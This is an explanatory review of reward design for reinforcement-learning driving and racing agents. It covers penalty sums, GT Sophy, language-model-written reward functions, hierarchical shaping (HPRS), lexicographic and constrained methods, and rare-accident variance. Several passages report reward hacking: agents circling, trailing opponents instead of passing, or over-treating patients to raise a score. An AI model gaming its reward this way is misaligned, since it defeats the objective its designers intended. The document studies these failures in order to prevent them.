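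These are properties of the reward functions, and the trained cars may have driven much better than the break-even rate. The rate matters when the car must choose between a risky trip and no trip, or when designers use the return to decide whether a policy is good enough.

Raising the collision penalty would, in theory, close the gap. For the intersection, where a successful crossing is worth 1, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to roughly 180,000 to match the drunk teenagers' level of risk.

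At that weight, a learner that crashed only once in 10,000 crossings would lose 18 points per crossing on average and would do better to stand still. It would probably stop driving long before it became that good. Knox and his co-authors accept that a large penalty can trap a learner this way. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves, but they did not test either idea.

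Some training programs also clip every reward to a fixed range, which can shrink a very large penalty. Knox lists this among the traps and gives the example of a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving. If the range is −1 to 1, clipping makes the penalty and the reward the same size.

### Five sound penalties that keep the car parked

Penalties can also be too strong in total even when each one is reasonable. Suppose a trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns nothing, and a collision carries a penalty of 100. If the car has a 3% chance of a collision on each trip, the penalty averages 3 points a trip, so driving earns a net 7 points on average and the car drives. If the chance of a collision rose above 10%, the car would stay parked, which seems sensible.

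The designers do the same for leaving the road, running a red light, blocking an ambulance and braking so hard that a passenger falls. Each has a 3% chance and a penalty of 100, and each passes the same test by itself. With n of these penalties, a trip is worth

10 − n × 0.03 × 100 = 10 − 3n.

With three penalties, driving is worth 1 point, and adding the fourth lowers that to −2. With all five, the expected total penalty is 15, driving is worth −5, and the best policy is to stay parked.

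The designers could lower every penalty to 60. The five failures would then subtract an expected 9 points, and driving would be worth 1. But driving would also be worth 1 for a car with a 15% chance of a collision and no other failures, although it would collide five times as often as the first car. The sum limits only the weighted total of the risks. A separate limit of 4% on the chance of each failure would allow the first car to drive and rule out the second.

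They could instead penalise staying parked by 6 points. Driving, at −5, would then score higher, so the car would drive, with all its original risks. If the failures are independent, something would go wrong on about 14% of trips. The time-step penalty at the intersection works the same way.

The example treats the risks as fixed. With practice the car might reduce each one to 1%, and the five penalties together would then average only 5 points a trip. An agent that has already learned to stay parked doesn't get this practice. Overlapping penalties worsen the problem, because a car that leaves the road and hits a tree loses 200 points for a single accident.

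### Tuned penalties in Gran Turismo

A sum of penalties can work well when designers have the means to tune it. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe GT Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Its reward was a hand-tuned weighted sum of these terms:

- Progress pays for the distance gained along the centre line of the track, but only while the car is on the course.
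- Passing pays for ground gained on each nearby opponent and charges for ground lost.
- The off-course penalty grows with the time spent off the course and the square of the speed.
- The wall penalty does the same for time in contact with a wall.
- The tyre-slip penalty applies when the tyres slide in a different direction from where they point.
- The any-collision penalty is a fixed charge for touching another car, whoever is at fault.
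- The rear-end penalty applies when the agent hits a car in front, and grows with the square of the difference in speed.
- The unsporting-collision penalty is an extra fixed charge for contact that was probably the agent's fault.

The weights and some of the terms differed between the three tracks. Only Sarthe, the fastest track, had the unsporting-collision penalty, and it had no tyre-slip penalty.

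When progress was its only reward, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent instead of passing, because following earned reward without risking a collision. Adding the passing term fixed this. The term also penalizes lost ground, so the agent could not gain reward by repeatedly falling back and overtaking, as the bicycle agent had by riding in circles.

The off-course penalty also made the agents faster. On the Maggiore track, agents trained with it averaged 114.47 seconds a lap and stayed within the course on 98% of laps, compared with 115.07 seconds and 90% for agents trained without it.

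Collisions were harder to handle, because avoiding them can conflict with speed. Racing rules allow some contact, and human judges called stewards decide from context which incidents deserve a penalty. The agent received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched. Wurman and his co-authors first tried to penalise the agent according to blame, but as they modelled blame more closely, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The team then penalised every collision, regardless of fault. At Sarthe, however, raising this penalty made the agent very timid, so they added the unsporting-collision penalty instead. When they later removed parts of the collision penalties as a test, the agent became markedly more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers objected again.

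An agent trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive, so weights that suit one set of opponents may not suit another.

The team used further tests, not just the final reward function, to choose which policy would race. They saved thousands of policies during training and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off the course. A committee reviewed scores and videos of the remaining candidates, the best of these raced each other, and test drivers then tried the finalists. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that.

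On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. They won the rematch on 21 October by 104 to 52. Its developers had changed the training, the network, the opponents and some of the rewards, so the improvement can't be credited to the rewards alone. In the rematch's race at Sarthe, GT Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human players received one penalty and two warnings.

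Several conditions made this tuning possible. Crashes in a game harm nobody, so the team could try many versions. Experts could recognise bad driving that no formula captured. The agent also raced on the same three tracks it had trained on, so it mattered little if the weights suited only those tracks. A road car has none of these advantages once it leaves the simulator.

### Reward terms written by language models

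Language models can take over some of this tuning. In Eureka (2023), a language model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful ones. *RDA* (2026) points out that two reward functions can have similar scores but fail in different ways, so the score alone is not enough to identify what to repair. For example, two cars might each complete 20% of their trips, with one failing the rest because it hits pedestrians and the other because it doesn't move.

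*When LLM Reward Design Fails* classifies errors in reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid worlds and simulated robots. Two kinds recurred. In the first, which the paper calls reward flooding, small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward in a task where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. In the second, the reward function relied on a false assumption about the environment, such as the wrong number for an action. Bonuses too small to have any effect were rarer.

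To repair such errors, a program trains an agent for 500 episodes and checks its average reward and success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns of reward hacking (earning high reward in a way that defeats the intended objective). If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak. The language model receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the final version. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

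| Task | No added reward | First version | After repair | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The first two tasks involve finding keys and opening doors, and repair appears to help a great deal on them. On LavaGap, the task with a deadly hazard, the first versions did worse than no added reward. The runs vary too much to tell whether the repaired versions also did worse.

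Much of the gain came from telling the model which errors are common. When it received only the numerical results, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With a fixed list of common errors but no specific warnings, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter test, Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all received the list and a full description of the environment before their first attempt. Repair then made no statistically reliable difference in any of six comparisons, although with ten runs each, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Misuse of action numbers and data fields also disappeared from the evaluated functions.

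Diagnosis can also make the reward worse. The simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking in every round. In response, the model removed reward terms that had been helping.

In one medical example, a reward function served one aim at the expense of another. *medR* (2026), a study of agents that learn treatment policies from patient records, compared reward code that language models wrote directly with the researchers' own method, which uses potentials. For sepsis, a function by GPT-5 scored 0.73 on survival but only 0.50 on a measure called competence, while the researchers' method scored more evenly. They conclude that the agent using GPT-5's function pursued survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

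### Arguments for and against a plain sum

A sum of penalties is easy to write down, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use it, because these algorithms take a single reward at each step. It needs no Lagrange multipliers and no separate critic for each cost. It can also be right to trade one real outcome against another. Most people accept a tiny increase in risk to get somewhere sooner, and a sum with the correct weights expresses that trade-off.

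The weights could come from outside the training process. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would add a penalty of $11.60 to a trip. They knew of no one who had trained a driving agent this way, and some outcomes, such as a frightened passenger, are hard to price.

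In practice, designers mostly choose weights by trial and error. Knox reports a later survey in which 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. His group also found that the best reward function for one algorithm or task can be inferior for another. Changing the algorithm may therefore require retuning the penalties, including those for safety.

Some requirements are not additive. Suppose one taxi service drops every passenger off halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. If the reward is proportional to progress, both earn the same, but Knox and his co-authors would much rather use the second. A passenger wants both to arrive and to be unhurt, and success at one doesn't make up for failure at the other.

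Summing rewards and penalties also allows enough small gains to offset any harm. Min, Kim and Huh's reward function for highway driving gives 0.5 points for each overtaking manoeuvre and subtracts 10 for a collision, so 20 manoeuvres offset one collision, ignoring a small penalty for changing lanes. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 would only increase the number of manoeuvres needed to 2,000.

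## A race car with seven ranked requirements

Designers can rank requirements instead of weighting them so that no number of small gains makes up for a collision. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) turns such a ranking into a reward. The title stands for hierarchical potential-based reward shaping, where "hierarchical" refers to the ranking.

The main example is a car on a walled track. The safety requirement is that it never touches a wall, and the target is that it completes a lap in bounded time. The five comfort requirements are that it stays near the centre of the track, stays above a minimum speed, stays below a maximum speed, keeps its steering angles small and keeps its commands smooth. These requirements can conflict. A car that stays above the minimum speed and never steers sharply will hit the wall at a tight bend. Safety therefore ranks above the target and the target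 above comfort, but the five comfort requirements are not ranked among themselves.

In 2019 Censi and colleagues had already proposed rulebooks, which rank driving rules by priority and use the ranking to judge the behaviour that a planning program produces. Berducci and his co-authors cite this work for the estimate that a self-driving car has more than 200 rules to consider. They point out that rulebooks don't specify how an agent could learn a policy from the rules, and that later methods for computing a policy assumed perfect knowledge of how the environment behaves.

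### From seven rules to one number

HPRS writes each requirement as a function f(s) that is zero or positive when the state satisfies the requirement. For the minimum speed of 2 metres per second, f is the car's speed minus 2. If l is the lowest value that f can take, the score of a target or comfort requirement is

c = 1 if f(s) ≥ 0, and 1 − f(s)/l otherwise.

A car at 1.5 metres per second has f = −0.5. The lowest possible value is −2, for a car at rest, so the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The score for the target is the fraction of the lap completed. The safety score is 1 while the car is clear of the walls and 0 when it touches one.

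With r₁ for safety, r₂ for the lap and r₃ to r₇ for comfort, the potential is

Ψ = r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂(r₃ + r₄ + r₅ + r₆ + r₇).

The safety score multiplies the lap score, and both multiply the comfort scores. A potential may depend only on the state, but the steering and smoothness requirements concern the car's actions, so the state must include recent commands. In the earlier version of the method, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, the agent observes its last three commands.

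Suppose the car is halfway round, a little slow and steering a little too sharply. The table compares this state with one where the same car is touching the wall. The last two rows use a weighted sum of the scores, first with equal weights and then with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for each comfort requirement. Berducci and his co-authors used the same two sets of weights for comparison in their experiments.

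| | Clear of the wall | Touching the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 0 |
| Lap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Centre of the track | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum speed | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Maximum speed | 1 | 1 |
| Steering | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Smoothness | 1 | 1 |
| **HPRS potential** | **3.78** | **0** |
| Sum with equal weights | 6.05 | 4.05 |
| Sum with decreasing weights | 2.39 | 1.14 |

Under HPRS, every state in contact with the wall has a potential of 0, and every other state has at least 1. Under the sums, a state in contact with the wall can score higher than a safe one. With equal weights, a car that has covered 90% of the lap and is scraping the wall, with the same comfort scores as in the table, gets 4.45. A safe car that has covered 10% of the lap and has a comfort total of 2.8 gets 3.9. Decreasing weights also allow this, because the five comfort weights add up to 1.25, more than the weight on safety.

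When the car is clear of the walls, the potential simplifies to 1 + L(1 + C), where L is the fraction of the lap completed and C is the comfort total, from 0 to 5. The same progress therefore raises the potential six times as much when C is 5 as when C is 0. Comfort adds almost nothing to the potential at the start of a lap, when L is near zero.

The shaping reward for a step is Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), so a crash immediately subtracts the whole potential, 3.78 points in the example. This avoids a problem from the lava grid, where the distance potentials were negative, so the fatal step earned a bonus.

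### Which policies stay optimal

Berducci and his co-authors prove that the best policy with this shaping is also a best policy for the base reward, which is 1 when the car completes the lap and 0 on every other step. The base reward doesn't measure comfort, and it covers safety only indirectly, because a collision ends the episode before the car can finish. A policy that completes the lap 99% of the time is worth 0.99, even if it steers violently.

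The proof assumes no discounting (γ = 1), so the shaping rewards of an episode add up to Ψ(sₙ) − Ψ(s₀). As in the lava grid, the potential of the last state must be zero, or it stays in the return. The published proof omits this condition. Using the formula as printed leaves an extra 0 in the return after a crash, 1 + L(1 + C) when time runs out, and 2 + C after a completed lap.

These leftovers can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy finishes the lap 60% of the time and crashes otherwise, while a slower one never crashes but is only 90% of the way round when time runs out. Both end with a comfort total of 4. Under the base reward, the fast policy averages 0.6 and the slow one gets 0. With the leftovers, a finished lap scores 1 + 6 = 7, so the fast policy averages 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. The slow one gets 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so it now ranks higher.

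Most designers would probably welcome that change, since it puts safety above the target. But the leftovers can also put comfort above the target. A car that finishes with a comfort total of 2 gets 1 + 4 = 5, while a car that runs out of time at 90% of the lap with a perfect comfort total gets 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. This happens because the lap score is graded, so a high comfort total can outweigh missing progress. Safety still ranks strictly above everything else because its score is either 0 or 1.

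Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but it would penalize the last step of a perfect lap, when the car would earn 1 point for finishing and lose a potential of about 7. Dividing the potential by 8, for example, would keep it below the goal reward, as in Müller and Kudenko's method.

### Why the trained cars drove more comfortably

Berducci and his co-authors trained agents with and without the five comfort requirements and measured how much of the time the cars satisfied each one. The requirements had a large effect on the trained cars, even though they enter only through the potential. If shaping left the set of optimal policies unchanged, such requirements could not make a comfortable policy better than an equally successful rough one.

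| Comfort requirement | Trained with comfort | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 39% | 33% |
| Above the minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
| Below the maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Small steering angle | 27% | 8% |
| Smooth commands | 70% | 32% |

Discounting offers one explanation. The shaping formula has no γ in it, but the agents trained with γ = 0.99. The formula then splits into two parts:

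Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) = [γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)] + (1 − γ)Ψ(s′)

The part in square brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. At every step, the rest gives the agent a reward equal to 1% of the potential of the state it reaches. This favors being in high-potential states, so it can change which policy is best.

If the car satisfies one more comfort requirement throughout a lap, this extra term adds about 0.25 to the discounted return, which is more than half of the 0.43 added by the reward for completing the lap. These figures are for a track 21.25 metres long, where a lap at 2.5 metres per second takes 8.5 seconds, or 85 decisions at ten per second.

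The comfort requirements may also have affected learning. Without discounting, all policies that always finish earn the same base reward, and shaping can influence which of them a training run finds. With γ = 0.99, however, faster laps earn more, so the cars that broke the speed limit most of the time do better under the base reward. The other cars slowed down, which is some evidence that the comfort requirements changed the objective itself. A run with γ in the shaping term and a potential of zero at the end of each episode would test this, but Berducci and his co-authors did not report one.

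Cars trained with the comfort requirements did much worse on one of them, staying above the minimum speed only 48% of the time, compared with 89% for cars trained without them. The cars trained without comfort were mostly above the maximum speed, so they also met the minimum. Slower driving makes it easier to steer gently, and ranking the classes doesn't resolve trade-offs within a class. The comfort scores are simply added together, so gains on steering and smoothness can outweigh a loss on speed. In a second driving task, where the car follows another vehicle, it kept the minimum comfortable distance 55% of the time when trained with the comfort requirements and 85% without them.

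### Eight simulated tasks

Berducci and his co-authors tested HPRS on eight tasks. In the cart-pole task, a cart balancing a pole has to tip it to get past an obstacle, so the comfort requirement to keep the pole balanced conflicts with the target. The lunar lander has to steer round an obstacle above its landing pad. A two-legged walker crosses flat ground in one task and ground with holes and obstacles in another. The car drives alone in one task and behind another vehicle in another. The last two tasks use a four-legged robot called the ant and a humanoid.

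The experiments compared HPRS with the expert-written reward for each environment, the two weighted sums, and two rewards based on formal logic, TLTL and BHNR. TLTL scores an entire episode with a single formula, while BHNR scores a sliding window of recent states, which gives the agent feedback more often. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent stayed safe and reached its target. Each figure comes from ten trained agents with 50 episodes each.

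| Task | HPRS | Expert reward | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | TLTL | BHNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 87% | 78% | 90% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Lunar lander | 91% | 72% | 91% | 91% | 0% | 49% |
| Walker, flat | 96% | 99% | 40% | 43% | 45% | 0% |
| Walker, obstacles | 85% | 29% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Car alone | 73% | 74% | 69% | 75% | 32% | 0% |
| Car behind another | 99% | 97% | 73% | 81% | 12% | 0% |
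| Ant | 90% | 96% | 73% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Humanoid | 74% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

HPRS was the only reward that worked reasonably well on every task. Its largest advantage over the weighted sums was on the walkers and the humanoid. On the car alone, the example that motivated the method, it did no better than the sums, and the results were still close when they included comfort (33% for HPRS against 32% and 35% for the sums). The HPRS cars stayed off the walls in 97% of episodes but finished the lap in only 73%, so about a quarter of episodes ended safely without a completed lap.

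The comparison does not show that multiplying scores beats adding them in general. Berducci and his co-authors tried only two sets of weights, and the comfort weights show that even the decreasing set does not express the intended order. A careful search might have found better weights, but Roy and colleagues' search with three requirements suggests that it would take a lot of computation.

The two logic rewards failed for a different reason. Each combines all requirements in one formula, so a single dominant requirement can hide the others. On the humanoid task, for example, TLTL agents were safe in 99% of episodes but never reached the target.

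To compare learning curves, the researchers needed a measure that didn't depend on the scale of any reward. They gave each episode the score

F = (1 if safe) + ½ (1 if the target was reached) + ¼ (average share of time that comfort requirements held).

Each weight is larger than all the later weights together, so a safe episode always scores higher than an unsafe one. F is itself a weighted sum, which works here because it uses a single average for all the comfort requirements. But averaging F over many episodes can reverse the priority order. A car that always drives comfortably and safely but never finishes scores 1.25. An equally comfortable car that either finishes or crashes averages more than 1.25 if it crashes on fewer than a third of its trips. Ranking single outcomes doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, as Knox and colleagues found with the driving rewards.

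### From the simulator to small real cars

The researchers also ran the policies on F1TENTH cars, which are a tenth of normal size and sense the walls with a laser scanner. They built the tracks in their laboratory, mapped them and trained the agents in a simulator. During training they varied the sensor noise, the maximum speed and how the steering and motor responded, so that the policies would tolerate differences between the simulated and real cars.

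One car completed a lap of the 21.25-metre track, and another followed a leading vehicle round a 13.5-metre circuit. Berducci and his co-authors published a video but no count of attempts or collisions, so the tests show that transfer is possible but not how reliable it is. They say the comfort requirements made transfer easier, because real motors can't follow abrupt commands. That is plausible, since the requirements made commands much smoother in simulation, but they did not report a real-world test of a car trained without them.

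### Safety rules that conflict or can't be met

The car behind another vehicle has two safety requirements, to avoid the walls and to avoid the vehicle in front. With scores a and b, its potential is

a + b + abL + abLC.

If the car must hit either the wall or the vehicle, both collisions leave the same potential of 1, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either. This hardly matters for toy cars, but for the delivery robot it would make hitting a person equivalent to hitting a lamp post. A designer could put people in a higher class than lamp posts, and the same multiplication would then apply between the two classes. Someone would still have to rank every pair of dangers that might conflict, and Berducci and his co-authors tested tasks with at most seven requirements.

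If the agent can't satisfy the top requirement, the shaping gives it no help with the target or with comfort. Suppose the delivery robot must stay two metres away from every pedestrian, and the pavement is too crowded for that. The safety score is 0, so the potential is also 0, wherever the robot is and however well it drives. HPRS also ends the episode at the first safety violation, so the robot may get very little practice.

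The ant's results show how much the rank of such a requirement matters. When trained with comfort requirements, the ant met its minimum speed 0% of the time. Because minimum speed was only a comfort requirement, the potential lost at most one term, and the ant still reached its target safely in 90% of episodes. The ant's only safety requirement is not to fall. If minimum speed had been a second safety requirement, the target and comfort terms would have been zero whenever the ant was too slow, and a slow but upright ant would have had a potential of 1 regardless of its distance from the target.

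A graded safety score would help the robot in the crowd, because keeping three quarters of the required distance would then score higher than keeping half. But it would also bring back the trade-offs the ranking was meant to exclude. With a safety score of 0.9, a comfort total of 4 and 90% of the trip completed, the robot would have a potential of 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95. A perfectly safe robot with the same comfort total but only 10% of the trip completed would have 1.5.

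### Strict priority with a separate value for each reward

Lexicographic reinforcement learning avoids combining the rewards into one number. The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by narrowing the set of policies in stages. With J₁ for the expected return of the most important reward and J₂ for the next, the stages are

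Π₁ = all policies with J₁(π) within ε₁ of the best possible value,

Π₂ = all policies in Π₁ with J₂(π) within ε₂ of the best value in Π₁,

and so on. If every ε is zero, the priority is strict.

One of their algorithms keeps a separate table of action values for each reward. In each state, it finds the highest value for the first reward and discards all actions that fall short of it by more than a tolerance τ. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way on the second reward, and continues down the list. Finally, it picks one of the actions left at random.

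The lexicographic method handles a requirement that the agent can't fully meet better than a constraint does. Suppose people bump into the delivery robot on at least 3% of trips whatever it does. A constraint of 1% then has no solution, and the designer has to know enough about the crowd to set a higher limit. The lexicographic method finds the policies with the fewest collisions and picks the fastest of them. The designer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is attainable, which Skalse et al. present as an advantage over constraints.

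Under strict priority, if driving carries a 0.1% risk of collision and staying parked carries none, the best policy is to stay parked, however valuable the trip. A small tolerance lets the car drive, but the designer must again choose an acceptable level of risk, this time relative to the safest policy.

The guarantee also depends on the tolerance τ. Skalse and his co-authors prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two action values. In general, nobody knows that difference beforehand. For a larger τ, they bound the loss on the two most important rewards, in the limit, by τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1. If a collision carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, a loss of 1 is as bad as a certain collision, so the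 bound guarantees nothing. The methods also offer no protection while the agent is learning.

With a threshold on the more important objective, the best next action can also depend on how much of the allowed risk the agent has already taken, which the state normally doesn't record. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that follow it. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) notes that this equation does not apply to the few earlier methods for such tasks, which are heuristics without guarantees. It also notes that agents trained with these methods can fail to reach the goal.

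### Constraints for safety and preferences for the rest

Another approach treats safety as a constraint and allows trade-offs only among the other objectives. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) look for policies that are Pareto optimal among the safe ones, meaning that no other safe policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A preference vector, with one weight per objective, then selects among these policies. For the race car, the designer could weight speed against smoothness without changing the limit on collisions.

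The search has to include the constraints from the start. If a policy that clips the walls were both faster and smoother than every safe policy, an unconstrained search would discard all the safe ones, and removing the unsafe policies afterwards would leave none.

Li et al.'s algorithm also protects the agent during training. It uses high estimates of uncertain rewards to encourage exploration, and high estimates of uncertain costs to avoid policies that might break a limit. With high probability, every policy the agent runs satisfies all the constraints. The gap to the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T episodes, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. A second version explores once without any preference and can then compute a policy for any preference the designer chooses.

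"Zero constraint violation" refers to expected costs, so a particular training trip can still end in a crash. The main guarantee also requires the designer to start with a policy that satisfies every limit with a margin, and to know that policy's costs. For driving, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits. If no such policy is available, an initial phase can learn one, but it may violate the limits by a bounded total amount. If the safety rules conflict so that no policy satisfies them all, the method has no solution, whereas a lexicographic method would still return the best policy for the highest-ranked rule.

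The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions, so they do not apply directly to the race car. The car observes 64 laser distances and its own speed, and it controls its steering and speed on continuous scales.

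## A driving policy built from a graph of options

Weights, rankings and limits all depend on how often a policy fails, but serious accidents are too rare for their rate to be estimated from ordinary driving. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) concluded from this that the learned part of a driving system should not be responsible for safety. In their design, a learned policy chooses manoeuvres from a graph of options, and a planner with fixed safety rules turns each choice into a path.

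### Why a penalty for rare accidents teaches so little

Suppose a car is learning to merge. A merge without an accident returns between −1 and 1, and an accident returns −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the expected return by pr. When r is much smaller than 1/p, a reckless policy that merges successfully a little more often can still have a higher expected return than a safer one. The penalty r therefore has to be at least about 1/p.

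Set r to exactly 1/p and, for simplicity, let every other merge return 0. Then

E[R] = −p × (1/p) = −1

E[R²] = p × (1/p)² = 1/p

Var[R] = E[R²] − E[R]² = 1/p − 1.

If one merge in a million ends in an accident, the expected penalty per merge is 1 and the variance is about a million. Estimating that penalty to within 10% takes about 100 million merges, or 79 years of driving at 25 seconds per merge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance is about as large when the returns from merges without an accident lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The accident rate they have in mind is one in a billion.

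The learning algorithm has to estimate a gradient, which is harder still. For one episode, the standard policy-gradient formula is

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make the action aₜ more likely. The program averages this over a batch of episodes, so actions from episodes with high returns become more likely.

A bold policy might average 0.9 when nothing goes wrong but have one accident in a million merges, while a cautious policy averages 0.5 and never has an accident. With a penalty of a million per accident, the bold policy is worth −0.1, which is 0.6 less than the cautious one. But about 99.9% of batches of 1,000 merges contain no accident, and in those the bold policy looks better by 0.4. In the rare batch with an accident, it looks worse by about 1,000. The average over all batches is correct, but nearly every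 update favours the bold policy. The rare large correction also makes every action in the fatal episode much less likely, although most of them had nothing to do with the accident.

Replacing the penalty with a constraint does not help. If the constraint allows one accident per million merges, the program still needs millions of merges to distinguish that rate from two per million. Early in training, the policy crashes often enough to learn from its crashes, but once it drives well, it produces almost no data on the accidents that remain.

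### What better sampling can repair

A common way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline from the return. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline depends only on the state and not on the chosen action. A good baseline can, for example, remove the difference in returns between light and heavy traffic. But subtracting a typical return of 0.5 from an accident's return of −1,000,000 changes almost nothing, and a baseline that predicts accidents must be learned from accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the variance would move into the baseline.

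Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider training only on the rare events that carry information about safety. If ordinary driving contributes zero to the gradient on average, leaving it out removes noise without biasing the gradient estimate. When one event in a million is informative and both kinds of event are equally noisy, the variance falls at least a millionfold. However, the informative events still have to occur. In the calculation above, all the variance comes from the accidents, so leaving out the other merges would gain nothing. Liu and Feng also warn that the learner needs near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show which actions prevented a crash.

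A simulator can make the rare events happen more often. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) trains an adversary that controls how the environment responds and learns to bring about the failure. The program then uses the results to estimate how often a fixed policy would fail in normal conditions. Suppose an adversary made every accident 10,000 times as likely, so that one merge in 100 ended in a crash. The program would then count each crash at a ten-thousandth of its penalty, or 100 points. The expected penalty would still be 1, but the variance would fall from a million to about 100, and 10,000 merges would give the accuracy that previously took 100 million. Such gains are harder to get in real traffic. Liu and Feng note that the variance of such reweighting can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most tests of this kind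 cover short scenes with few vehicles.

Large-scale simulation has also become practical since 2016. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a system called GigaFlow simulates 1.6 billion km of driving in ten days. That distance equals four billion merges of 400 metres, which would produce about 4,000 accidents if one merge in a million ended in an accident, but only about four if one in a billion did.

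These accidents also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained planners by self-play, in which the policy also drives the other cars, for up to 100 billion agent steps. The planners caused about ten times as many collisions in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following, as in self-play traffic. Longer training did not steadily reduce the difference. GigaFlow addresses this by varying the reward weights during training, which gives the simulated drivers different habits.

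The variance argument is therefore strong against plain sampling but weaker against a simulator that samples dangerous situations more often. Neither kind of sampling can show that simulated accidents resemble real ones.

### From the graph to a path on the road

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a double merge as their example. Cars arrive from the left and the right, and some from each side have to cross to the other within 100 metres. The agent receives its target side 300 metres before the merge area. At about 60 km/h and ten decisions per second, an episode lasts roughly 250 steps.

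The option graph works like a flowchart. Each decision starts at the root and follows one branch at every node:

- The root separates preparing for the merge from being in the merge area.
- The next choice is to stay in lane or to change to the left or right.
- For a lane change, the car can "go", "push" or "stay". When it wants to move from lane 2 to lane 3, these set its target to lane 3, the line between the lanes, or lane 2.
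- Another node chooses whether to accelerate, slow down or keep the same speed.
- A chain of nodes goes through the nearby vehicles and labels each one "give way", "take way" or "offset", which means keeping a distance from it.

Neural networks learn to make these choices, while engineers specify the structure of the graph and the rule that translates a completed path into a set of "desires": a target speed, a target position across the road and a label for every nearby vehicle.

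The planner, which involves no learning, turns the desires into ten positions spaced 0.1 seconds apart. It looks for the trajectory with the lowest weighted sum of costs for missing the target speed, missing the target position and ignoring the labels. If the car would reach a crossing point at time t and the other vehicle at time t′, the cost for "give way" is

max(0, t′ + 0.5 − t).

For example, if the car would arrive after 0.6 seconds and the other vehicle after 0.4, the cost is 0.3. The cost falls to zero once the car arrives at least half a second after the other vehicle. Since this is only a cost, the planner can trade a smaller gap for an improvement elsewhere. It cannot trade away the hard constraints, which forbid the car from leaving the roadway or coming close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time.

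The graph also reduces the variance of the gradient, which grows with the number of decisions in an episode. Once the car has chosen to change lanes and "go", the nodes that label vehicles can learn from episodes of two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 steps. The nodes near the root can decide once a second instead of ten times. Both changes cut the number of decisions by about a factor of ten.

### A demonstration without measurements

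Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the lower bound on the variance. They also prove that the policy-gradient formula does not require other drivers to behave as a Markov process, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters. They argue for the benefits of the graph but do not measure them.

The researchers started with networks that imitated human drivers. They then divided the simulated cars into two groups and trained one while the other drove with a fixed policy, switching roles over ten rounds. They published videos of the results but no success rates, collision counts or comparisons with other methods. Because the simulator, planner and data were proprietary, they described the experiment as "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment".

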